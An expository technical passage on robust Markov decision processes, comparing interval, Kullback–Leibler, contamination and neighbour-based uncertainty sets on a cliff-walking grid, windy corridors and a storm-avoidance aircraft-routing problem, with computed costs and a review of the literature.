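For *interval* sets, each next cell has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. To find the worst-case probabilities, the algorithm sorts the cells from worst to best and gives each its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst cell until that cell reaches its upper limit, moves on to the next worst, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1.

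Suppose a fall costs 100 and has a probability between 0 and 0.01, staying in place costs 4 in total and has a probability between 0 and 0.10, and moving right costs 2 and has a probability of at least 0.85. The lower limits add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to assign. The fall gets 0.01, staying in place gets 0.10, and moving right gets the last 0.04, which brings it to 0.89. The worst-case cost is 0.01 × 100 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.89 × 2 = 3.18.

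Iyengar also uses sorting to solve a related case, where the set limits the sum of the absolute differences between the new probabilities and the nominal ones. Nature moves probability from the best outcomes to the worst one until it reaches the limit.

A third kind of set uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution $p$ is from the nominal distribution $q$. The set contains every $p$ with

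$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{q(s')} \le \beta$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal, and a larger radius $\beta$ gives a larger set. Write $x(s') = c(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$ for the total cost of landing in $s'$. Iyengar shows that the worst expected cost, rewritten here for costs, is the smallest value over $\lambda > 0$ of

$$\lambda \beta + \lambda \log \sum_{s'} q(s')\, e^{x(s')/\lambda}$$

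This leaves a search over the single number $\lambda$, however many next cells there are. The function is convex, so we can find its minimum by bisection, which checks the slope in the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the minimum, and repeats.

The same derivation gives the worst distribution itself:

$$p^*(s') \;\propto\; q(s')\, e^{x(s')/\lambda}$$

The worst-case model multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost of landing there or, in terms of rewards, as the state's value decreases. A fall with a nominal probability of zero therefore keeps a probability of zero, which matters when choosing the uncertainty set.

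Suppose the nominal slip probability of 0.001 comes from one slip in 1,000 test moves at each cell beside the cliff. Iyengar sets $\beta$ with a standard large-sample approximation, which is rough with only one observed slip. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, $\beta$ is 3.84 divided by twice the number of observations, or 0.0019 here. The worst slip probability in this set is about 0.0035. At the last cell beside the cliff, $\lambda$ is about 78, so the tilt multiplies the odds of a fall relative to a safe move by 3.5. It would raise the odds of an outcome only one move worse than the safe one by 1.3%.

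Under this set, the edge path has a worst-case cost of about 16.2, so the planner takes the detour. The hazard's effect on the plan spreads outward over successive sweeps. Because the hazard has a high cost, the worst-case distribution puts more probability on it, which raises the robust cost of the cells next to it. If the agent can slip into one of those cells from further away, the next sweep shifts probability towards that cell too.

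### Where the method came from

Grand-Clément traces robust Markov decision processes to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. They used what is now called an sa-rectangular set and noted the similarity to Shapley's 1953 stochastic games, a two-player version of the Markov decision process. They also had an early form of robust policy iteration, but Iyengar objects that they didn't show that their procedure for evaluating a policy converges.

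Givan, Leach and Dean introduced interval models in 1997. In 2001, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider studied convex sets and gave a robust recursion, but Nilim and El Ghaoui say they didn't prove it. Iyengar also complains that Satia and Lave, like Bagnell's group, took the set as given and didn't explain how to construct one from data.

Iyengar's technical report and the work of Nilim and El Ghaoui then appeared almost together, with journal versions in 2005. Both built sets from statistical confidence regions and showed that the resulting problems are tractable. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with introducing the sets based on KL divergence, but argues that their early report, which applied the method to routing aircraft, used the robust Bellman equation without justifying it. Iyengar justifies the equation using rectangularity, an idea from the economists Epstein and Schneider. The name "s-rectangular"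 dates from 2013.

### What the computation costs

Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". For the discounted problem, they find that KL sets multiply the work of standard value iteration by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If the set is instead a list of $K$ possible distributions for each state and action, the work is multiplied by $K$.

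Iyengar's timings are less encouraging. They come from randomly generated problems with ten actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, using a set that approximates the KL one:

| States | Standard value iteration | Robust value iteration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.8 s | 5.4 s | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 33 s | 84 s | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136 s | 650 s | 4.8 |

Both methods needed about 154 sweeps, so all the extra time went into the inner problem. In theory, the ratio should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, which rises by only about a quarter between the first row and the last, but the measured ratio more than tripled. It stayed below the theoretical limit, though Iyengar acknowledges that the limit might fail for larger problems and adds that the code still needed optimising. On a grid, the overhead should be much smaller, because the inner problem involves only the four or five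 cells where a move can end, however large the map is.

Policy iteration, the main alternative, computes the complete worst-case values of one policy, improves the policy, and repeats. Grand-Clément expects it to need much more computation than value iteration, because each round requires solving nature's decision process. But in Iyengar's tests it needed three or four rounds, and with 2,000 states it took 323 seconds, about half as long as robust value iteration.

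The s-rectangular version is harder to compute because the best choice may be a random mixture of actions, as with the doors, which makes each update a small game. With an sa-rectangular set, the planner solves one inner problem per action and picks the lowest result. Grand-Clément cites fast methods for several common s-rectangular sets.

Linear programming solves standard Markov decision processes efficiently but works less well for robust ones. Iyengar points out that the natural robust version isn't a convex problem. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for some sa-rectangular sets, but it needs a separate group of variables for every deterministic policy, or 10²² groups for the cliff grid. For s-rectangular sets, a convex formulation from 2025 can approximate the optimal values.

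### What the robust value guarantees

The robust value is an upper bound on the policy's expected cost under every model in the set. With rewards instead of costs, it is a lower bound on expected return. On the cliff grid, the robust policy's expected cost from the start is at most 15 if the slip probability is at most 0.01.

The limit may not hold if the true model is outside the set. An agent with two cliff cells still to pass has a robust value of 4.94. If the true slip probability is 0.05, the expected cost of following the robust policy from there is 12.5.

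When the set comes from data, the guarantee is only as reliable as the set. Grand-Clément states that if the set contains the true model with a probability of at least 95%, the policy achieves its robust value or better with at least that probability. But the set has to contain the whole model. If each of the cliff grid's 148 state-action pairs had its own 95% confidence set, estimated from independent data, all of the sets would contain the truth at once only about 0.05% of the time. To raise that to 95%, each set would need a confidence level of about 99.97%. The policy can still achieve its robust value when some of the sets don't contain the truth, but the guarantee no longer applies.

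The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the agent will stay out of the hazard. Robust value iteration still minimises an expected cost, and a fall is one term in that cost. With three cliff cells left to pass, the robust policy continues right along the edge, where the worst-case chance of a fall is 3.0%. Stepping up would reduce that chance to 1%, but its expected cost is 6.94, compared with 6.88 for moving right.

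## Which uncertainty sets move the path away from the hazard

A robust planner compares the worst case of each route, and on the cliff grid the detour is two moves longer than the edge path. An uncertainty set therefore moves the path only if it adds a worst-case penalty to the edge path that exceeds the one it adds to the detour by the equivalent of at least two moves. Many sets don't do this because they are too small or leave out the fall. Others add the same danger to every move, so the planner stays beside the cliff because the edge path has fewer moves.

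### Slip intervals

In the simplest set, the slip probability beside the cliff lies in an interval. The worst case is again the top end, so the rest of the interval makes no difference. The path moves if the top end is above the break-even slip probability of about 0.0021. Suppose the nominal value is 0.001. If the engineer sets the top end at twice that, 0.002, the edge path has a worst-case cost of 14.85, and the robust planner follows the edge like the standard planner. If the engineer sets it at three times the nominal value, 0.003, the worst-case cost is 15.77 and the robust planner takes the detour.

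An agent already on the edge needs a wider interval before it will leave. With three cliff cells still to pass, stepping up becomes the better move only when the top of the interval exceeds about 0.0103. With two cells to pass, the threshold is 0.020. With one, no interval is wide enough, because the agent runs the same risk of slipping whether it steps up or right, and stepping up leaves it further from the goal.

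The interval also has to cover the right quantity, which is the probability that a move ends in the cliff. Suppose moves never end in the cliff but may fail and leave the agent in place, with any probability up to 0.5. In the worst case every move takes two attempts on average, so the edge path takes 26 attempts and the detour 30. This wide interval doubles the robust value but doesn't change the path.

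Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, tried an interval wide enough to change the path. In their version of Cliff Walking, a move has a small chance of taking the agent to a different adjacent cell, and the uncertainty set lets that chance vary within a range. The optimal policy for the nominal model moves along the cliff's edge, while the optimal policy for the worst model tends to keep away from it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a grid of 4 rows and 6 columns. However, both the robust and non-robust methods in that paper also had to keep the expected collision penalty below a limit, so the longer path reflects both the uncertainty set and the limit.

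### Kullback–Leibler sets and impossible falls

Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to intervals because, they say, intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. A move beside the cliff has only two outcomes, a fall or a safe move, so a KL set is equivalent to an interval whose ends depend on the set's radius. With a nominal slip probability of 0.001, a radius of about 0.0005 is enough to reach the break-even point and move the path away from the cliff.

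Even that small radius lets the slip probability more than double. Around a nominal value of 0.1, the same radius would allow a rise only to about 0.11. Under the large-sample rule from the previous section, 1,000 test moves in each cell give a radius of 0.0019, and the robust planner takes the detour. After about 3,800 moves, the radius shrinks to 0.0005. If the observed slip rate is still 0.001, the robust planner returns to the edge. This is reasonable because the edge path is better on average at that rate and the data have made 0.0021 implausible.

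With a smaller nominal slip probability, the set needs a larger radius to reach the break-even point. How much larger depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. Write $q$ for the nominal distribution and $p$ for a candidate that nature might choose:

| Nominal slip probability | Radius needed with $D(p \,\|\, q)$ | Radius needed with $D(q \,\|\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
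| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 0 | no radius is enough | 0.002 |

The middle column uses the form from the previous section, which Nilim and El Ghaoui call the relative entropy model. Its term for the fall is $p \log(p/q)$, where $q$ is the nominal probability of a fall and $p$ is the probability nature chooses. This term grows as $q$ shrinks, and at $q = 0$ it is infinite for any $p$ above zero. No finite radius, however large, therefore allows a fall that the nominal model rules out. Sets based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which divides squared differences by the nominal probability, behave the same way. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes such sets as preserving the nominal support, meaning that nature can use only next states that have nonzero probability under the nominal model.

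The algorithm of Wang and colleagues draws several possible next states from the nominal simulator, then picks one at random, favouring those with low value. The agent therefore trains on more falls than the simulator alone would give it, but only if the simulator sometimes produces a fall.

The right-hand column reverses the arguments. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this the likelihood model, because it contains every $p$ under which the observed frequencies $q$ would be likely enough. The term for the fall is now $q \log(q/p)$, which is zero for any $p$ when $q = 0$. This leaves only the term for the safe move, $-\log(1-p)$, so a radius of $\beta$ allows any slip probability up to $1 - e^{-\beta}$.

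The likelihood form allows for the fact that a clean record can't rule slips out. By the large-sample rule, the worst slip probability after 50 clean moves is still 0.038, and the robust planner takes the detour. It returns to the edge after about 900 clean moves per cell. (An exact calculation asks for 1,400, as we saw earlier. The large-sample rule is unreliable when the count is zero, and at 900 moves it discards slip probabilities that would still produce a clean record 15% of the time.)

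Nilim and El Ghaoui define the relative entropy model only for a nominal distribution without zeros. But the example they suggest is the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the observed frequencies, and these often contain zeros. One repair is to add an imaginary slip to the count. After 1,000 clean moves, this gives a nominal slip probability of about 0.001, and a radius of 0.0005 then moves the path. After 50 clean moves, it gives about 0.02, which is so far above break-even that the imaginary slip alone makes the standard planner take the detour, and robustness doesn't change the path.

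### Contamination sets

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a set with no such blind spot. With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model $\bar P$, and with probability $R$ nature sends the agent to any state at all:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \bigl\{\,(1-R)\,\bar P(\cdot \mid s,a) + R\,q \;:\; q \text{ any distribution over states}\,\bigr\}$$

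They call this the R-contamination model and take the idea from robust statistics. It makes the inner problem easy to solve, because nature's best choice is always the state with the lowest value. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the model on the grounds that the exact uncertainty set is rarely known in practice.

On a grid, though, the set has an odd effect. If the cost of a move depends only on the state and action, the robust values satisfy

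$$V(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\,c(s,a) + \gamma(1-R) \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Bigr] + K, \qquad K = \gamma R \max_{s'} V(s')$$

The constant $K$ is the same for every state and every action. In a task that never ends, it works like a fixed charge on each move, and its discounted total is $k = K / (1 - \gamma(1-R))$ under any policy and from any starting state. Now write $W(s) = V(s) - k$ and substitute. The constants cancel, which leaves

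$$W(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\,c(s,a) + \gamma(1-R) \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s')\Bigr]$$

This is the standard Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. The robust policy is therefore the nominal policy for a smaller discount factor, which gives less weight to future rewards. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) states the same result and takes it as a sign that these sets have limited applicability. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the smaller discount factor for tasks with a fail state of value zero, where the constant is zero, and interprets it more favourably, to mean that a smaller discount factor gives more robustness.

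Robust planning protects against the shifts in the uncertainty set, but a planner that discounts the future more heavily may well take more risks near a hazard. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal stays there and receives a reward of 1 per move forever, while an agent that falls into a pit receives nothing from then on. A shortcut to the goal carries a 5% risk of the pit, and the safe route takes two extra moves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra moves reduce the value of reaching the goal by 2%, so the standard planner takes the safe route. With $R = 0.02$, the robust planner also allows for a 2% chance of being sent to the pit on every move, including the two extra ones. This lowers the effective discount factor to 0.970, so the extra moves reduce the value by 5.9% and the robust planner takes the shortcut.

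The cliff grid has no discounting and its runs end, so the equivalence doesn't apply exactly, but the planner has the same incentive. With $R = 0.01$ and no slips in the nominal model, the worst-case model gives each move a 1% chance of sending the agent over the cliff from wherever it is, including the row meant to be safe. A route of $n$ moves then has a probability $F = 1 - 0.99^n$ of ending in a fall and a worst-case cost of $199F$, which is 24.4 for the edge path and 27.8 for the detour. The robust planner therefore chooses the edge path, and by a wider margin than the standard planner does.

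The calculation is correct, but the uncertainty set describes a different danger from a cliff. If a pit could open under the agent at any moment, the best response would be to get to the goal quickly.

Some other sets share this problem. Wang and Zou point out that the contamination set lies inside the total variation set, which allows up to $R$ of the probability to shift from some next states to others. (The total variation set is therefore at least as conservative, since a larger set can't improve the worst case, though Wang and Zou conclude that it is less conservative.) When the nominal move is certain to succeed, the two sets are identical. A likelihood set around such a move is also a contamination set, with $R = 1 - e^{-\beta}$. The figures in the KL table hold only under the assumption that a fall is possible only beside the cliff.

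### Why the set should follow the geometry of the grid

In *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang and Hong (2023) modify the contamination set so that nature may send the agent only to a neighbouring state. Their example is a drone, which a gust can push to a nearby position but not to the other side of the map. A state counts as a neighbour if at least one action leads there under the nominal model. Beside the cliff, stepping down leads over the edge, so the cliff is a neighbour, and nature may push the agent over even when the agent steps right. The set can therefore include transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model without allowing jumps across the map.

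On the cliff grid, with $R = 0.01$, the restriction reverses the robust planner's choice:

| Where nature may send the agent | Edge path | Detour | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (nominal model) | 13 | 15 | edge path |
| Any cell | 24.4 | 27.8 | edge path |
| Neighbouring cells only | 22.8 | 16.2 | detour |

The detour's total penalty is more than 15 in the last row mainly because the start is next to a cliff cell, so the first move is risky on either route. In the middle row of the map, the worst outcome of a move is that the agent is pushed one cell back or down to the edge, and it can usually climb back from there.

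Hwang and Hong report the same pattern in Cliff Walking, using agents that learn from experience instead of planning from a model. The standard learner walks directly above the cliff. The learner with the full contamination set fails to find a safe route, and the two learners with neighbour sets stay farther from the cliff. Hwang and Hong think the full set makes the agent overestimate danger in general instead of associating it with the cells near the cliff. The derivation above supports this, since the penalty $K$ does not depend on where the agent is.

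An engineer who knows what might change can choose an even more specific uncertainty set. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses a grid of 5 rows and 7 columns with five models, one calm and four with wind from different directions. In each windy model, a move has a one-in-four chance of being followed by a gust that pushes the agent one cell downwind. Obstacles in this grid act as walls, so a gust can't push the agent into one. Like the steady-wind set in the corridor example, this set isn't rectangular.

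Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, measured how much it helps to know which part of the model can change, using a 6-by-6 cliff grid. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. With some probability, the agent slips one cell towards the cliff instead of making its move. The state also includes a random number from 1 to 36, which comes with a small random penalty and has no effect on movement. Only the slip probability can change between environments. The unstructured uncertainty set allows distortions of the position and the random number together, while the structured set allows distortions of only the position.

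Both sets use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes. The fraction is $\delta$, so a smaller $\delta$ means more pessimism. The estimated values from the start are:

| Method | $\delta = 0.8$ | $\delta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no shift) | −1136 | −1136 |
| Unstructured set | −1222 | −1448 |
| Structured set | −1191 | −1416 |

The structured set raises the estimate by a little over 30 in both cases. That removes more than a third of the added pessimism at $\delta = 0.8$, but only a tenth at $\delta = 0.4$. All these values are for an agent that moves at random, so the experiment shows that structure changes the estimate, but not whether it changes the path. If structure did change the path, it would probably move the path away from the cliff. Pessimism about the random number adds roughly the same penalty to every step, which favours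 shorter routes.

### Sets that are too large

With a large enough uncertainty set, falling immediately can have a lower worst-case cost than any route to the goal. On the cliff grid, the full contamination set with $R = 0.25$ gives the edge path a worst-case cost of 100.6 and the detour 101.6. Stepping off the cliff on the first move has a cost of exactly 100, so the robust policy does that. Raising the penalty for a fall to 1,000 makes the agent head for the goal again, but along the edge, and the worst-case costs of the two routes differ by only about 1%.

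An uncertainty set can also leave the planner with no preference between policies. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two states, only one of which pays a reward. From the other state, one action reaches the reward with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi = 0$ and neither action works. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, so every policy is robustly optimal, including one that always takes the action with half the chance of success.

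Singh and colleagues came close to this in a medical simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Discharge from intensive care gives a reward of 1 and death gives −1. Their standard estimate for one treatment policy was −0.04. With an unstructured set at $\delta = 0.8$, the milder of the two settings above, the estimate fell to −0.94. That leaves very little room for any other policy to look worse, so the estimate is little help in choosing between policies. A structured set, in which only the patients' glucose levels could behave differently, gave −0.66.

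### Shifts outside the set

Narrowing the set has a drawback too, because a robust policy has no guarantee against shifts outside it. In a synthetic test with one-step decisions, Singh and colleagues found that their structured set gave more accurate estimates than the unstructured set for moderate shifts but did worse for large ones.

Neighbour sets rely on the premise that moves that are impossible in the nominal model stay impossible. Hwang and Hong also build the list of neighbours from the moves the agent makes in training, and their convergence proof assumes that the list includes each cell's worst neighbour. If the agent never stepped off the cliff from a particular cell in training, nature can't push it off from there, and the problem of zero counts returns.

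A hazard that moves is harder to deal with. Suppose the robust planner allows for slip probabilities of up to 0.01 beside the cliff and chooses the detour, with a robust value of 15. Then a hole opens in the sixth column of the middle row. The agent walks into it at a cost of 106, even if it never slips. On the edge path, it would have reached the goal in 13 moves.

If the cliff instead grows by one row, the edge path goes over it on the second move, at a cost of 101, while the detour still reaches the goal in 15 moves if the agent never slips. But the detour now runs along the edge, and with a slip probability of 0.01 its cost is 23.8, well above the robust value that was supposed to be its upper limit. The empty row gave some protection against a change outside the uncertainty set, but only because the cliff happened to grow in the right direction.

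To guard against a moving hazard, the engineer has to include the movement in the uncertainty set. If the edge of the cliff might crumble, the set can allow a 1% chance of a fall when the agent enters any of the ten cells beside it, and the robust planner will choose the detour. If the engineer allows the same chance in every cell as a precaution, the set becomes the contamination set again, and the agent's path follows the edge again.

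## Experiments that compare the two plans

When the model is known, a full comparison of a nominal and a robust plan needs the cost of each plan in the nominal model and in its own worst model. In the earlier cliff-grid example, where the slip probability could be anything from 0 to 0.01, the edge path costs 13.9 in the nominal model and 21.9 in its worst model, while the detour costs 15 in both.

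Robust value iteration gives the robust plan's worst-case cost directly. For the nominal plan, Nilim and El Ghaoui provide a version of the robust update that keeps the policy fixed instead of choosing actions. The update still uses the worst distribution for each move, and repeated sweeps converge to the policy's highest expected cost under any model in a rectangular set.

### The smallest complete comparison

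In *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, Buffet and Aberdeen report all four costs for a problem with a single decision. The agent repeats one of two actions until it reaches the goal. The first action costs 0.9 when it fails and 0.8 when it succeeds. Its nominal chance of success is 0.3, but the true chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The second action costs 1 per attempt and is known to succeed with probability 0.3. The nominal policy uses the first action and the robust policy uses the second.

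| Policy | Nominal model | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 2.90 | 8.90 | 1.70 |
| Robust | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The robust policy's cost is 0.43 higher if the nominal model is right and 5.57 lower in the worst case. Like the detour on the cliff grid, it has the same cost in every model because it never takes the uncertain action.

The nominal policy is still better over much of the range. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, its expected total cost is $0.9/p - 0.1$, which is below the robust policy's 3.33 whenever $p$ is above about 0.26, or over 60% of the interval. But the cost rises steeply at low $p$, so if every value of $p$ is equally likely, the nominal policy costs 3.52 on average and the robust policy is slightly better.

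Buffet and Aberdeen also tried a larger problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They divided the car's position and speed into a 32-by-32 grid, sampled 1,000 transitions for each cell and action, and built 95% confidence intervals from the samples. Robust planning multiplied the calculated time to the goal by more than 2.5. The intervals are fairly narrow with that many samples, but the car needs many moves to get out, and the worst-case probabilities within the intervals can make each move a little worse. The increase reflects the pessimism of the calculation and doesn't show how much longer the robust policy would take in the average model.

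### Cliff walking with a large uncertainty set

In the Cliff Walking experiment by Wang and colleagues, the nominal policy follows the cliff edge and the policy for the worst model avoids it. A move goes as intended with probability 0.9, to each side with probability 0.04 and backwards with probability 0.02. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A fall gives −10 and sends the agent back to the start. The discount factor is 0.8.

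An agent that walks right along the edge therefore has a 4% chance of falling on each move, about 19 times the break-even slip probability of the worked example. The rewards and the discounting help to explain why the nominal policy still follows the edge. The penalty for a fall is a tenth of that in the worked example, and steep discounting means that any delay sharply reduces the value of reaching the goal. The goal's reward of 100 is worth 6.9 at the start if the goal is 13 moves away, but only 4.4 if it is 15 moves away.

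Wang and colleagues built the worst model by shifting as much probability as a KL radius of 0.4 allowed, for each cell and action, onto the outcome that brings the agent closer to the cliff. This raises the chance of slipping over the edge from 4% to 31%. An agent that tries to step away from the cliff has a 24% chance of going backwards over it, up from 2%. Ten moves along the edge would end in a fall about a third of the time in the nominal model and 97% of the time in the worst one. The researchers computed the cautious policy by running standard value iteration on this worst model.

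This procedure differs slightly from robust value iteration, which gives extra probability to the outcome with the lowest value. Far from the cliff, that outcome may be a push away from the goal rather than towards the edge. The two rules should mostly agree close to the cliff, which is where the path changes.

A radius of 0.4 is also very large. By the large-sample rule from earlier, it is the radius you would use after about ten test moves per cell and action, though the rule is rough with so few. The experiment shows that a radius this large changes the path, but a much smaller one might have been enough. Wang and colleagues show the policies as arrows on a map and don't report their returns, so we can't tell how much return the robust policy gives up in the nominal model.

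They then tried to learn the robust policy without constructing the worst model. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with the resampling method described earlier. For each move here, the method draws five outcomes from the nominal simulator and favours those with low value, using weights that imitate the exponential tilt of a KL set.

At their setting, when two cells differ in value by 1, the algorithm is 12 times as likely to pick the worse one, so it nearly always picks a fall if one is among the five draws. Each draw has a 4% chance of being a fall, so at least one of the five is a fall 18% of the time. The agent therefore falls between four and five times as often as in the nominal model, though less often than in the constructed worst model. After 20,000 training runs, its policy closely resembled the robust one and kept away from the cliff.

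On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot run, the same method earned less reward than the standard one under the nominal dynamics but more when they were perturbed.

### A windy grid with three corridors

The best route can depend on the model even when no hazard is involved. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses a grid called "windy walk", where wind delays the agent but never ends the run. Six of the grid's 36 cells are walls, which separate three corridors. When the agent tries to move east, it either succeeds or is blown one cell west. The probability of being blown west is $\alpha$ in the top corridor, $\alpha^3$ in the middle one and $\alpha^6$ in the bottom one, where $\alpha$ can take 25 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.5. Every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the discount factor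 is 0.95.

In a long corridor where the wind blows the agent back with probability $w$, the agent advances $1-2w$ cells per move on average. The table shows how many moves the agent needs per cell of progress.

| $\alpha$ | Top corridor | Middle corridor | Bottom corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | no steady progress | 1.33 | 1.03 |

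When $\alpha$ is small, the optimal policy goes straight from the start to the goal. As $\alpha$ grows, the optimal policy detours through the middle corridor and, at still larger values, through the bottom one. A nominal planner with a low estimate of $\alpha$ sends the agent straight into the strongest wind. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent is as likely to go back as forward in the top corridor, so it drifts at random until it reaches the far end.

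More wind never helps an agent that is heading east, so the worst case is $\alpha = 0.5$, and the robust policy is the standard policy for that value. Zouitine and colleagues use the grid to test a method that doesn't know this in advance. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), finds the robust policy by solving a series of ordinary problems:

1. Solve the current model with standard value iteration.
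2. For each cell and action, keep the lowest value from all the models solved so far.
3. In each cell, choose the action for which this value is highest. These choices form a candidate policy.
4. Simulate the candidate policy 300 times at each of the 25 wind settings, and find the setting with the lowest average return.
5. If that return matches the value from step 2 at the start, stop. Otherwise, make that setting the current model and repeat.

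The method found the worst wind setting after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration. It searches for a worst model once per round, whereas robust value iteration solves an inner problem for every cell and action in every sweep. Whether this saves time depends on how hard the search is. Here each round takes 7,500 simulated runs. Zouitine and colleagues compare the methods by number of updates, not computing time.

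Windy walk is an easy test, because a single number controls the wind everywhere and its worst value lies at the end of the range. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that IWOCS is not guaranteed in general to reach the robust value. The two doors from earlier, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, show how IWOCS can fail. Suppose nature may remove the reward behind either door or both.

If only the left door gives a reward, an optimal agent gets 4.74 by starting with the left door and 3.84 by starting with the right one, because it misses one reward and then always goes left. If only the right door gives a reward, the two values are swapped. After the method solves both models, the lower of the two values for each door is 3.84.

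The candidate policy then picks one door, say the left, and gets no reward in its worst model. Removing the left reward alone is enough to cause this, so the search may keep returning a model that the method has already solved and never reach the one where neither door has a reward. The method would then keep calculating a value of 3.84 when the guaranteed return is 0.

### Routing an aircraft around a possible storm

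The experimenters chose the uncertainty set in both of these grids for illustration. *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, by Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, starts from a practical problem, the flight delays that storms cause in the United States. At the time, planners often treated an area with a predicted storm as closed, even though many of these storms never appeared.

Their example is a flight of 360 nautical miles on a grid with 8-mile spacing. A storm may occupy a strip 8 miles deep that begins 160 miles from the start and extends 192 miles to either side of the direct route. Every 15 minutes, or 120 miles, the pilot gets a weather update and chooses a new heading. The nominal chance that a storm will still be there at the next update is 0.80, and the chance that one will form if the strip is clear is 0.25. The state consists of the aircraft's position and whether there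 is a storm in the strip.

The pilot always knows the weather in the area the aircraft can reach in the next 15 minutes, so the aircraft doesn't fly into the storm under either plan. The risk is turning too late. By simple geometry, an aircraft that heads for the corner of the strip from the beginning flies about 47% further than the direct route. One that flies straight for the first 120 miles flies about 65% further if it then finds a storm in the way, but has no delay if the strip is clear.

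Nilim and colleagues compare three strategies. Always avoiding the strip causes a delay of 51.5% of the normal flight time, slightly more than the geometric minimum because of the grid. The nominal plan has an expected delay of 8.02% if the storm probabilities are exact. They write that nobody can know the probabilities exactly, so the real delay without the robust algorithm will be at least 25.1%. Under uncertainty, the robust plan has "almost 10% less delay" than the nominal one. This difference seems to be in percentage points, because they also describe the gap between 51.5% and 8.02% as 43.3% less delay. The robust plan's delay would then be roughly 15%.

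Robust planning here is a compromise between relying on the forecast and ignoring it. With no uncertainty, it gives the nominal plan. If the uncertainty set includes a case where the storm is certain to be there, the robust planner's best option is to fly around it.

Nilim and colleagues plot the delays under uncertainty against the size of the uncertainty set, but don't state which probabilities they used to calculate them. The nominal plan doesn't depend on that size, so its expected delay could rise from 8.02% to 25.1% only if the probabilities used to evaluate it changed. Each delay is most likely the worst case over the set. In that case "at least 25.1%" is too strong, because the true probabilities could differ from the nominal ones without being the worst in the set, and the nominal plan's delay would then be lower.

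The plot also includes unrealistically large amounts of uncertainty. The nominal probabilities correspond to 100 observed transitions from each weather state. With those counts, zero uncertainty is at 106 on the plot's scale and a 95% confidence set is at about 109 by the study's formula, but the scale runs to 260. The 95% set allows a storm to form between updates with a probability of up to 0.36, compared with the nominal 0.25. The set at 260 allows up to 0.94, a probability that 100 observations would rule out. Nilim and colleagues report that the delay is very sensitive to small amounts of uncertainty, so even a realistic set may make a large difference, but they don't say at which level the nominal plan's delay reaches 25.1%.

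The study also omits one of the four delays. At zero uncertainty, both plans have a delay of 8.02%. A planner that prepares for errors would use a plan made for a higher level of uncertainty, and the study does not report that plan's delay when the forecast turns out to be exact. The results therefore show how much delay robustness can prevent, but we cannot tell from them how much it adds when the forecast is right.

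The robust algorithm required modest extra computation, running in 8.32 seconds against 3.83 for the nominal one. This ratio of 2.2 is within the range of Iyengar's timings. Faster methods have appeared since. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that its specialised algorithms make robust value iteration substantially faster than general-purpose solvers do, on test problems that include an empty 4-by-4 grid.

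### Tests at the worst case and in between

The robust policy has the lowest worst-case cost by definition. If both planners have calculated correctly, the nominal policy can't do better in a worst-case test, so the test only measures the size of the gap between the two policies.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures this gap in three small models. Runs there never end, and the measure is the long-run average reward per move in the worst case:

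| Model | Nominal policy | Best possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| II | −1 | −0.075 | 0.925 |
| III | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In models I and III, the nominal planner chose the risky policy no matter how many iterations it ran, because that policy is the best one for the nominal model and each sweep brings the planner closer to it.

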